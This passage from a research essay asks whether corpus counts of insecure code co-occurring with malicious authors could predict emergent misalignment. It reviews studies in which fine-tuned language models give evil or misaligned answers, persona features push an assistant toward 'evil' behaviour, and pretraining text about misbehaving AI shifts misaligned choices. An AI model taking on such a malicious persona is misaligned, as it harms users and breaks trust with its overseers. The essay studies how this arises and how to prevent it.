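For insecure code, a team could take 10,000 forum answers with a safe database query, replace it with the unsafe version, and label the intent again. If the flaw made the classifier label 2% of innocent authors malicious, about 200 labels would change. A rate of 0.2% would change only about 20 labels, but could still turn a true lift of 1 into a measured lift of 2. The team would therefore need many thousands of pairs to rule the problem out.

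*UNMASK* (2026) automates the search for irrelevant patterns that a classifier may rely on. One language model proposes patterns, each with a short program that detects it, and another model edits the texts. The swaps for insecure code should use flaws common among careless programmers, because if the edit adds a secret login name, a change in the intent label may be correct.

Human labels can distinguish the two cases in the table of double flags. Suppose people read 10,000 documents that both classifiers flagged. They would expect to find both concepts in about 156 of them if the true lift is 10, and in about 16 if it is 1.

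A different person should label each concept, without knowing the hypothesis or the machine labels. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that human evaluators of chatbot answers also merged separate criteria into a few overall impressions. If one reader wrongly saw both concepts in 1% of the documents that had neither, the sample would contain almost 100 false cases. If two readers each made unrelated mistakes 1% of the time, only about four documents would wrongly get both labels.

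With outside records, no reader has to guess the motive. Besides the court records and developers' own reports mentioned earlier, a team could use package registries such as npm and PyPI, which host shared code for programmers to download and remove packages that turn out to be malicious. Public databases also list vulnerabilities in ordinary software, most of which are honest mistakes. The team could estimate how often an intent classifier mistakes carelessness for malice by measuring the share of ordinary vulnerable packages it labels malicious.

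The records might also give an estimate of the association without a count of the whole corpus. Epidemiologists study rare diseases by comparing a group of patients with a group of healthy people, and the same design would work here. In the invented corpus, 1% of documents by malicious authors contain insecure code, compared with 0.098% of the rest. Samples of 10,000 from each group would contain about 100 and 10 such documents. The usual measure in these studies is the odds ratio, which doesn't depend on how common malicious authors are:

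odds ratio = (20,000 × 997,020,000) / (980,000 × 1,980,000) ≈ 10.3

It is close to the lift of 10 because both concepts are rare. The comparison group has to be ordinary packages chosen without regard to flaws, since a group chosen for its vulnerabilities would contain insecure code by definition.

A malicious package may do its damage directly, for example by stealing passwords, without creating a vulnerability in someone else's program, so it may not count as insecure code. The investigators who removed it may also have judged the motive from the code, which would bring back some of the circularity. Package authors may also differ from people who answer questions on forums.

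### Measuring the model's own associations

Someone could object that these precautions address the wrong question, because the result of fine-tuning depends on what the model already associates with insecure code. To find those associations, we should measure the model's own state, including its biases. Two studies from 2026 measured this state before fine-tuning and predicted which questions would later get harmful answers.

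In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. Before fine-tuning, they averaged the activations at the end of each training prompt to find the centre of the training data. They also recorded the activations at the end of each of 822 questions that people had asked chatbots, and measured each question's distance from that centre as 1 minus the cosine similarity. GPT-5.4 then scored the fine-tuned model's answers to these questions from 0 to 100 for evil.

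Questions closer to the training data got more evil answers. The researchers measured this with Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and is −1 when one exactly reverses the other. The average was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, including four with insecure code. In the same models before fine-tuning, it was −0.07.

The correlation of −0.73 overstates how well the method would predict the result for a single question. Li and colleagues first grouped the questions into bins of up to 20 and averaged the scores, which removes much of the variation. They also reported the layer of each model with the strongest correlation, although they found the pattern in many layers. On three of the four datasets, questions that allowed more freedom in the answer were also closer to the training data, so that freedom might explain part of the result. They found no such relationship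 on the fourth dataset, insecure code.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, predicted each question's harmlessness score after fine-tuning. They measured how strongly the question's activations pointed in 150 random directions, then fitted a regression to predict the scores from those measurements. On held-out questions, the regression explained about 20% to 50% of the variation in the scores, and 22% to 38% for a model fine-tuned on insecure code. Activations from the pretrained model, before any training as an assistant, worked about as well as those from the finished assistant.

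That last result suggests that the model already contains something useful for the prediction after pretraining. But the regression uses no information about the fine-tuning data, so it may only learn which questions invite harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the model's earlier state determined everything, each question would get nearly the same score whichever narrow dataset was used for fine-tuning, which did not happen. The conference abstract of *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* adds that the overlap between the activations of training prompts and test questions could help explain the scores.

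Li and colleagues argue that their result counts against the persona explanation. They told models to act evil, or showed them examples of evil answers, and found no consistent link between distance and evil. When models were told to act evil, however, the correlation averaged −0.08 but ranged from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another. Instructions and fine-tuning clearly have different effects, but fine-tuning could still favour a malicious persona that appears more readily on some questions than on others.

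Neither study shows that an association in the web text caused the misalignment. Both measure activations on prompts, not on the insecure answers. If someone fine-tuned a model on the same requests with secure answers, the centre of the training prompts and every question's distance from it would be the same. Yet the secure-code control in the original experiment showed no similar misalignment. The distance helps predict where the effect of fine-tuning will spread, but it can't explain why insecure code makes the answers malicious.

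The measured state also reflects everything that happened to the model before fine-tuning, including its training as an assistant. Two prompts may produce similar states because they have the same format. Li and colleagues rewrote training data as code or as advice while keeping its content, and misalignment differed greatly between the versions, falling by 52.5% on average. A count of the two concepts would be the same for both versions.

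Researchers can partly recover co-occurrence from word vectors, as described earlier, but no such formula recovers document counts from these activations. Two corpora with different lifts could produce much the same model. A researcher can therefore show that a model associates insecure code with malice by measuring the model, but still has to examine the documents to show that the model learned this from ones by malicious authors.

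## Would an accurate count predict what fine-tuning does?

Even if a team solved all these problems and knew that the lift between insecure code and malicious authors is 10, that number would predict the result of fine-tuning only if an association's frequency in the corpus determines how strongly a model acts on it. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption by changing the training data and by tracing behaviour back to particular documents. Frequency matters in some of their experiments, but equal amounts of text can have very different effects, and some large changes to the count have no visible effect. A correct count would therefore at best suggest the direction of a change, not its size.

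### A corpus with a known composition

Researchers who generate a corpus know every count in it exactly. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to generate text in an artificial language. Each prompt is a sequence of three to six "ideas", and the program writes each idea as a short string of symbols that varies between uses, much as people phrase the same thought differently. A domain, which is like a subject such as medicine, determines which ideas appear and which tend to follow each other, while a task determines which of those ideas belong in the answer.

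Every task has two acceptable answers. In the easiest task, they are the last idea in the sequence, which the researchers labelled "aligned", and the first, which they labelled "misaligned". The labels are arbitrary, so the experiment has no harmful content and tests only how a habit spreads.

They pretrained four copies of the smallest GPT-2 on corpora in which 32.5%, 55%, 77.5% or 100% of the answers were misaligned, then trained every copy to give aligned answers to all tasks. They then fine-tuned each copy briefly on misaligned answers to one task in one domain, and measured how often it gave misaligned answers in the other 95 combinations of task and domain. They did this once with the easiest task and once with the hardest, in which the answer is every idea in the prompt that belongs to a particular half of all the ideas.

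| Task used for fine-tuning | Misaligned answers elsewhere, as the pretraining share rises from 32.5% to 100% | Same rate divided by the rate in the fine-tuned combination |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | Stays between 15% and 18% | Stays between 0.27 and 0.31 |
| Hardest | Rises from about 7% to about 15% | Rises from about 0.20 to about 0.37 |

For the hardest task, misaligned answers in pretraining made the later misalignment spread further, even after allowing for a stronger effect in the combination used for fine-tuning. For the easiest task, tripling the share of these answers made almost no difference. The figures seem to include any misaligned answers that the models still gave before the last fine-tuning, but both tasks started from the same four models, so those answers should have raised the figures for the easiest task too. With only one model per share, chance may explain some of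 the rise.

This experiment varied a base rate, not an association. According to Askin and colleagues, the program chose between the two answers separately for each example, so a misaligned answer to one task did not make a misaligned answer to another more likely, and the lift between them was 1. Misalignment still spread between tasks. In another experiment in the same artificial world, fine-tuning on the easiest task raised misaligned answers by 41 percentage points in a task about the most and least frequent ideas, and by 34 points in a task about the ends and middle of the sequence. In five other tasks, the rise was between 0 and 5 points. The researchers attribute this pattern to the structure that some tasks share.

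A co-occurrence count would have predicted no spread to any of these tasks. Perhaps the second stage of training, which taught aligned answers to every task at once, created a link that the pretraining text lacked. Askin and colleagues leave open whether natural language behaves the same way, because the series of large pretraining runs needed to test this would cost too much.

### Adding and removing text about AI

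In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed the natural-language text that models learn from, in a few large steps. They tested whether text about misbehaving AI systems makes a model misbehave when it plays an AI assistant. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a stage called midtraining.

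For one model, the researchers used a blocklist to remove text about AI, including general discussion as well as negative mentions of intelligent non-human characters, such as the computer HAL 9000. The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, which they replaced by repeating documents that had passed. For two other models, they kept all the web text and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the tokens, that showed AI systems behaving either badly or well in high-stakes situations.

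Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and other material on AI safety, and the synthetic documents covered the same situations. It wrote another 1,503 from textbooks, and the researchers generated no synthetic documents for these.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
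|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Changing the pretraining text changed behaviour, which is good evidence that the text affects behaviour. The results give little support to the idea that the effect is proportional to frequency, because the two sets of synthetic documents were the same size, yet one lowered misaligned choices by 36 percentage points and the other raised them by only 6. The rise also did not carry over to the textbook questions.

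Many of the documents about aligned AI describe an AI that considers a harmful action and then decides against it. Adding these documents made the model much less likely to choose the harmful action, but it would also raise a count of documents that mention both an AI and a harmful action.

The blocklist result is harder to interpret because the blocklist covered AI in general. The filtered model was trained on less text of every kind about AI, so the fall from 45% to 31% might not come only from the loss of negative portrayals. Tice and colleagues suggest that this model had also not learned about the considerations behind harmful actions.

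The differences partly survived post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. With a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model with documents about aligned AI 9%. But the model with documents about misaligned AI, which had done worse than the unfiltered model before post-training, now did better. Ranking these two finished models by the amount of text about misaligned AI in their training data would have put them in the wrong order. The researchers had only one pretraining run per condition, so they couldn't measure how much two identical runs would differ.

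They also report that adding more text about well-behaved AI did not protect a model against emergent misalignment. They never changed how often insecure code and malice occur together, so this result doesn't refute the explanation based on that association. A direct test would add or remove insecure code by malicious authors, pretrain the model again, and repeat the insecure-code fine-tuning. Each of their pretraining runs took about 20,000 H100 hours, or about $40,000 at the $2 per hour assumed earlier, and a comparison needs at least two runs.

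### Which web pages activate the features behind misalignment?

Another approach starts from the misaligned model and works back to the web text. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) does this with sparse autoencoders, the small networks mentioned earlier. For each token, a sparse autoencoder approximates the activations at one layer, a list of several thousand numbers, as a weighted sum of a few features chosen from a very large set. For two of the models in the study, it picks 64 features per token out of about 131,000. Developers train the network to make the approximation as close as possible. Many of the resulting features respond to something people can describe, such as sarcasm.

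The researchers fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and, for comparison, on good advice about the same subjects. They looked for features that were more active after training on the harmful advice and picked about 30 per model whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment. To test each feature, they added it to the activations of a well-behaved model. About a fifth of the candidates made the model give misaligned answers. The strongest, which normally activates on attempts to turn an assistant "evil", produced misaligned answers 62% of the time in Google's Gemma 3 27B. Fine-tuning on harmful advice had produced them at most 35% of the time.

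Vetter and colleagues then took one million web pages from an open corpus, split equally among 24 topics, and ranked them by the average activity of each of 23 such features. The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of abuse and coercive control, sarcastic opinion pieces, and texts about getting around restrictions. Many came from blogs and from fan sites about fictional characters.

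Features related to villains and domination were concentrated in a few topics. Features related to sarcasm and rule-breaking were spread much more widely, and for some features no topic supplied more than 10% of the top 1,000 pages. An even spread over 24 topics would put about 4% in each. Searching by topic would therefore miss most of these pages. Counting malicious authors would also miss many pages, because people who describe villains on fan sites usually mean no harm.

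If such pages taught the model its misaligned persona, further training on them might bring out that persona. The researchers tested this with three features. For each, they selected 1,000 suitable pages from the highest-ranked ones, had a language model write a user request for each page, and cleaned up the text without changing its content or tone. Fine-tuning on these human-written pages did not reliably cause misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.58%, in Gemma 3, and 32% of that model's answers were incoherent.

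GPT-4o-mini then used each page only as inspiration for a new question and answer. After fine-tuning on these synthetic pairs, up to 10.42% of Gemma 3's answers were misaligned and fewer than 10% were incoherent. Some of that effect came from the synthetic form alone, since pairs inspired by random web pages led to 3.96% misaligned answers in the same model. The content evidently matters too, but the same content had little effect as ordinary web text.

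Vetter and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The developers of the four models haven't published their training data, so the open corpus is only a proxy for it. A page can activate a feature without having helped to create it. The synthetic pairs differ from the human-written pages both in their question-and-answer structure and in being phrased by a language model. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences, and the researchers suggest testing human-written questions and answers. The ranking also can't serve as a count, because it uses equal numbers per topic and the real web has far more pages on some topics than on others.

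### Removing the examples that seem responsible

Rosser and Lee (Alignment Forum, 2026) tried to remove habits from a model by removing the fine-tuning examples that seemed to teach them. The counts in fine-tuning data are small enough to check. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model that had finished midtraining, on about 25,000 examples of an assistant's replies. They then scored each example for how much it seemed to contribute to a habit, removed the top 10% or 25%, and fine-tuned again from the same starting point.

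One habit was telling users that their feelings are valid. About 0.2% of the examples, or roughly 50, combine "valid" with words such as "feelings" or "concern". The researchers used several scoring methods to choose 2,500 examples to remove at a time, but the model used the phrase just as much as before. For most of the seven habits studied, removing the highest-scoring examples worked no better than removing random ones. The main exception was refusing harmful requests.

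The 2,500 examples may not have included all 50. One of the scoring methods, an LLM judge, was instructed to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect influences such as deference to the user. In a second experiment that avoids this uncertainty, Rosser and Lee deleted the asterisks that mark bold text from all the training examples, so the fine-tuning data contained no bold text. The share of answers with bold text did not fall.

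They suspect that the model learned these habits before fine-tuning, as part of an assistant persona, and that almost any assistant data would bring them out. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone also produced politically liberal answers and a tendency to present both sides of an issue. If they are right, a count of the fine-tuning data would miss the cause, which lies in an earlier stage of training.

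Their methods worked much better when the cause was a known part of the data. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method then had to choose 6,000 examples to remove:

| Method for choosing the examples | Share of the bad advice found | Bad examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | | 6,000 | 18.72% |
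| Random choice | 50.3% | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC, an influence method | 70.8% | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Comparison of activations | 67.6% | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Simple classifier on activations | 76.4% | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 97.3% | 163 | 0.00% |

The LLM judge found nearly all of the bad advice, and removing it eliminated the misalignment. A count would be a good guide in a case like this, because one distinct source causes the behaviour. Even here, the number of bad examples doesn't fully determine the result. Filtering by comparing activations left about 190 more bad examples in the data than filtering with EK-FAC did, but the resulting model gave only half as many misaligned answers. Differences between training runs may explain part of that gap.

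In the experiments on habits, the researchers fine-tuned only a small set of added parameters on 1% of the full dataset. The resulting model gave a usable answer about half the time, compared with 98% for the published version of OLMo 3. A fuller training run might teach the model more new habits from the data instead of bringing out ones it already had, and the new habits might be easier to remove.

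### Passages that state a fact and passages that change an answer

Facts are simpler than personas, and researchers can check which passages state them. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compared passages that state a fact with passages that make a model more likely to give that fact as an answer. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a web corpus of 365 million passages, and searched all of it for the sources of 5,415 facts, such as which country Carleton College is in.

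They developed an influence method called TrackStar. It uses gradients, which describe how each of a model's parameters would have to change to make a text more likely. TrackStar computes the gradient for a training passage and for the correct answer, compresses both into shorter lists of numbers, applies some corrections, and scales each list to a length of 1. The product of the two lists is then their cosine similarity:

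influence = G(passage) · G(answer)

Embedding search uses the same measure to compare texts, but here it compares two changes to a model. A high value means training on the passage should also make the answer more likely.

The researchers compared TrackStar with BM25, the word search described earlier, and with an embedding model called Gecko. They checked whether the top ten passages included one that supports the fact. They also trained the finished model for a single step on each retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

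| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top 10 | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word search) | 84.5% | 0.83 percentage points |
| Gecko (embeddings) | 82.6% | 0.54 percentage points |
| TrackStar (influence) | 51.5% | 2.11 percentage points |

Word search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but TrackStar was better at finding passages that influenced the model. Wrong search results don't fully explain the difference. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, those that the dataset lists as stating a fact raised the model's probability for that fact by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for those that TrackStar chose.

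Many of the influential passages only made an answer seem plausible. For example, the top passage for a question about where an Ethiopian man died was about someone else with the same first name. Others were noise, such as a podcast announcement that ranked first for a question about the city where Cadillac was founded.

Counting documents that contain both insecure code and a malicious author is like counting passages that mention both Carleton College and the United States. The passages counted may not be the ones that lead the model to connect the two. The comparison somewhat favours TrackStar, because its formula estimates something close to the effect of one extra training step on a finished model, which may differ from the effect a passage had during the original training. Chang and colleagues also found that TrackStar retrieved more supporting passages as models grew and trained for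 longer, so the gap between passages that state a fact and passages that influence the answer could be smaller for today's much larger models.

Influence scores can't simply replace counts, because they are unreliable for single documents. They depend on approximations and miss how documents reinforce or cancel each other. In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) therefore averaged the scores over groups of documents. They divided documents from OLMo 3's training corpus into 576 bins, one for each combination of WebOrganizer's 24 topics and 24 formats. They then sampled up to 10,000 documents from each bin and calculated the bin's average influence on four standard tests.

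The bin of customer-support documents about literature had the strongest positive influence on SocialIQA, a test of social common sense, but a strongly negative influence on tests of knowledge in the social sciences and in science and mathematics. So a document's influence depends on the behaviour being measured and can change sign.

To check these scores, the researchers made the model "unlearn" influential documents and compared the damage with the effect of unlearning random documents on the same topic. Unlearning the influential documents clearly did more damage on SocialIQA. The evidence for this difference was weak on the science and mathematics test, and the other two tests didn't show it. Averaging makes the scores steadier but doesn't guarantee that they identify a cause.

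Matlin and colleagues sampled the bins evenly so that they could compare them, which means that their scores measure average influence per document regardless of how many documents a bin contains. A count measures the number of documents regardless of their influence. As a rough approximation that ignores interactions, a prediction needs both:

total influence ≈ number of documents × average influence per document

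If the 20,000 documents with both concepts in the invented corpus had an average influence of 1 unit, and 5,000 news stories about saboteurs had an average influence of 8 units, the news stories would have twice as much total influence. The count of 20,000 would be correct but would leave out the main source of the association.

### Why a correct count could still mispredict

Developers often repeat some documents in training. OLMo 3's developers repeated higher-quality documents more often, and Matlin and colleagues removed the copies before scoring the documents. Suppose that half of the 980,000 innocent documents with insecure code in the invented corpus are good tutorials, and that a developer uses each tutorial five times. The training text would then contain 2,960,000 documents with insecure code, counting repeats, of which 20,000 have a malicious author. The lift in that text would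 be about 3.4, although the lift among distinct documents is still 10.

A team that knew the number of copies could correct the count, but it would also need to know how much the model learns from each repetition. Chang and colleagues found that influential passages were less likely to state a fact when it was extremely common in the corpus. They suggest that the model may have learned such facts early, so further examples hardly changed it by the end of training. In that case, doubling the number of examples of a frequent association could have less effect than doubling the number for a rare one.

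The order of training documents also matters, and a count does not record it. Tice and colleagues added synthetic documents throughout training in some models and only near the end in others. Before post-training, the late additions changed behaviour more, although they used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. After post-training, the pattern was less clear. Models trained on documents about aligned AI made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time when the researchers added the documents throughout training, and 15.2% when they added them only in the last 1%.

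Rosser and Lee also found signs that an example's effect depends on what the model has already learned when it reads the example. Removing examples reduced the "valid" phrase somewhat more when they started from a version of OLMo 3 that had not gone through midtraining. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, a 2026 position paper, similarly argues that the examples that most influenced a model in the past need not be the best ones to train it on next.

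The task can matter as much as the subject. In natural-language experiments, Askin and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful answers about medicine, finance or sports, written as advice, tutoring, critiques or summaries. Misalignment spread more easily to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. Training on harmful medical advice, for instance, would affect financial advice more than medical summaries. A count by subject would suggest the opposite, since medical advice shares much more vocabulary with medical summaries than with financial advice. This may be one reason the distances between a model's activations, described earlier, help predict which questions get harmful answers.

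Format could also explain a mismatch between corpus counts and the results of the insecure-code experiment. In the experiment an assistant answers a request, while malicious code on the web may appear mostly in repositories, news reports and forum posts. Even if the lift were the same in every format, pages that resemble an assistant's reply might influence the results far more than other pages, and a single total would not show this.

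A model can connect ideas that never occur in the same document. One question from Chang and colleagues was about a Dutch man's native language, and the most influential passage said he was born in Amsterdam. The passage doesn't state his language, but a model that has learned elsewhere that people in Amsterdam speak Dutch can make a good guess. A count of documents containing both the man's name and "Dutch" would leave this passage out.

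A model could link insecure code to malice in the same way, through a function that both a manual and a thieves' forum mention. There are a huge number of possible intermediate steps, and the table of counts doesn't show which ones the model uses.
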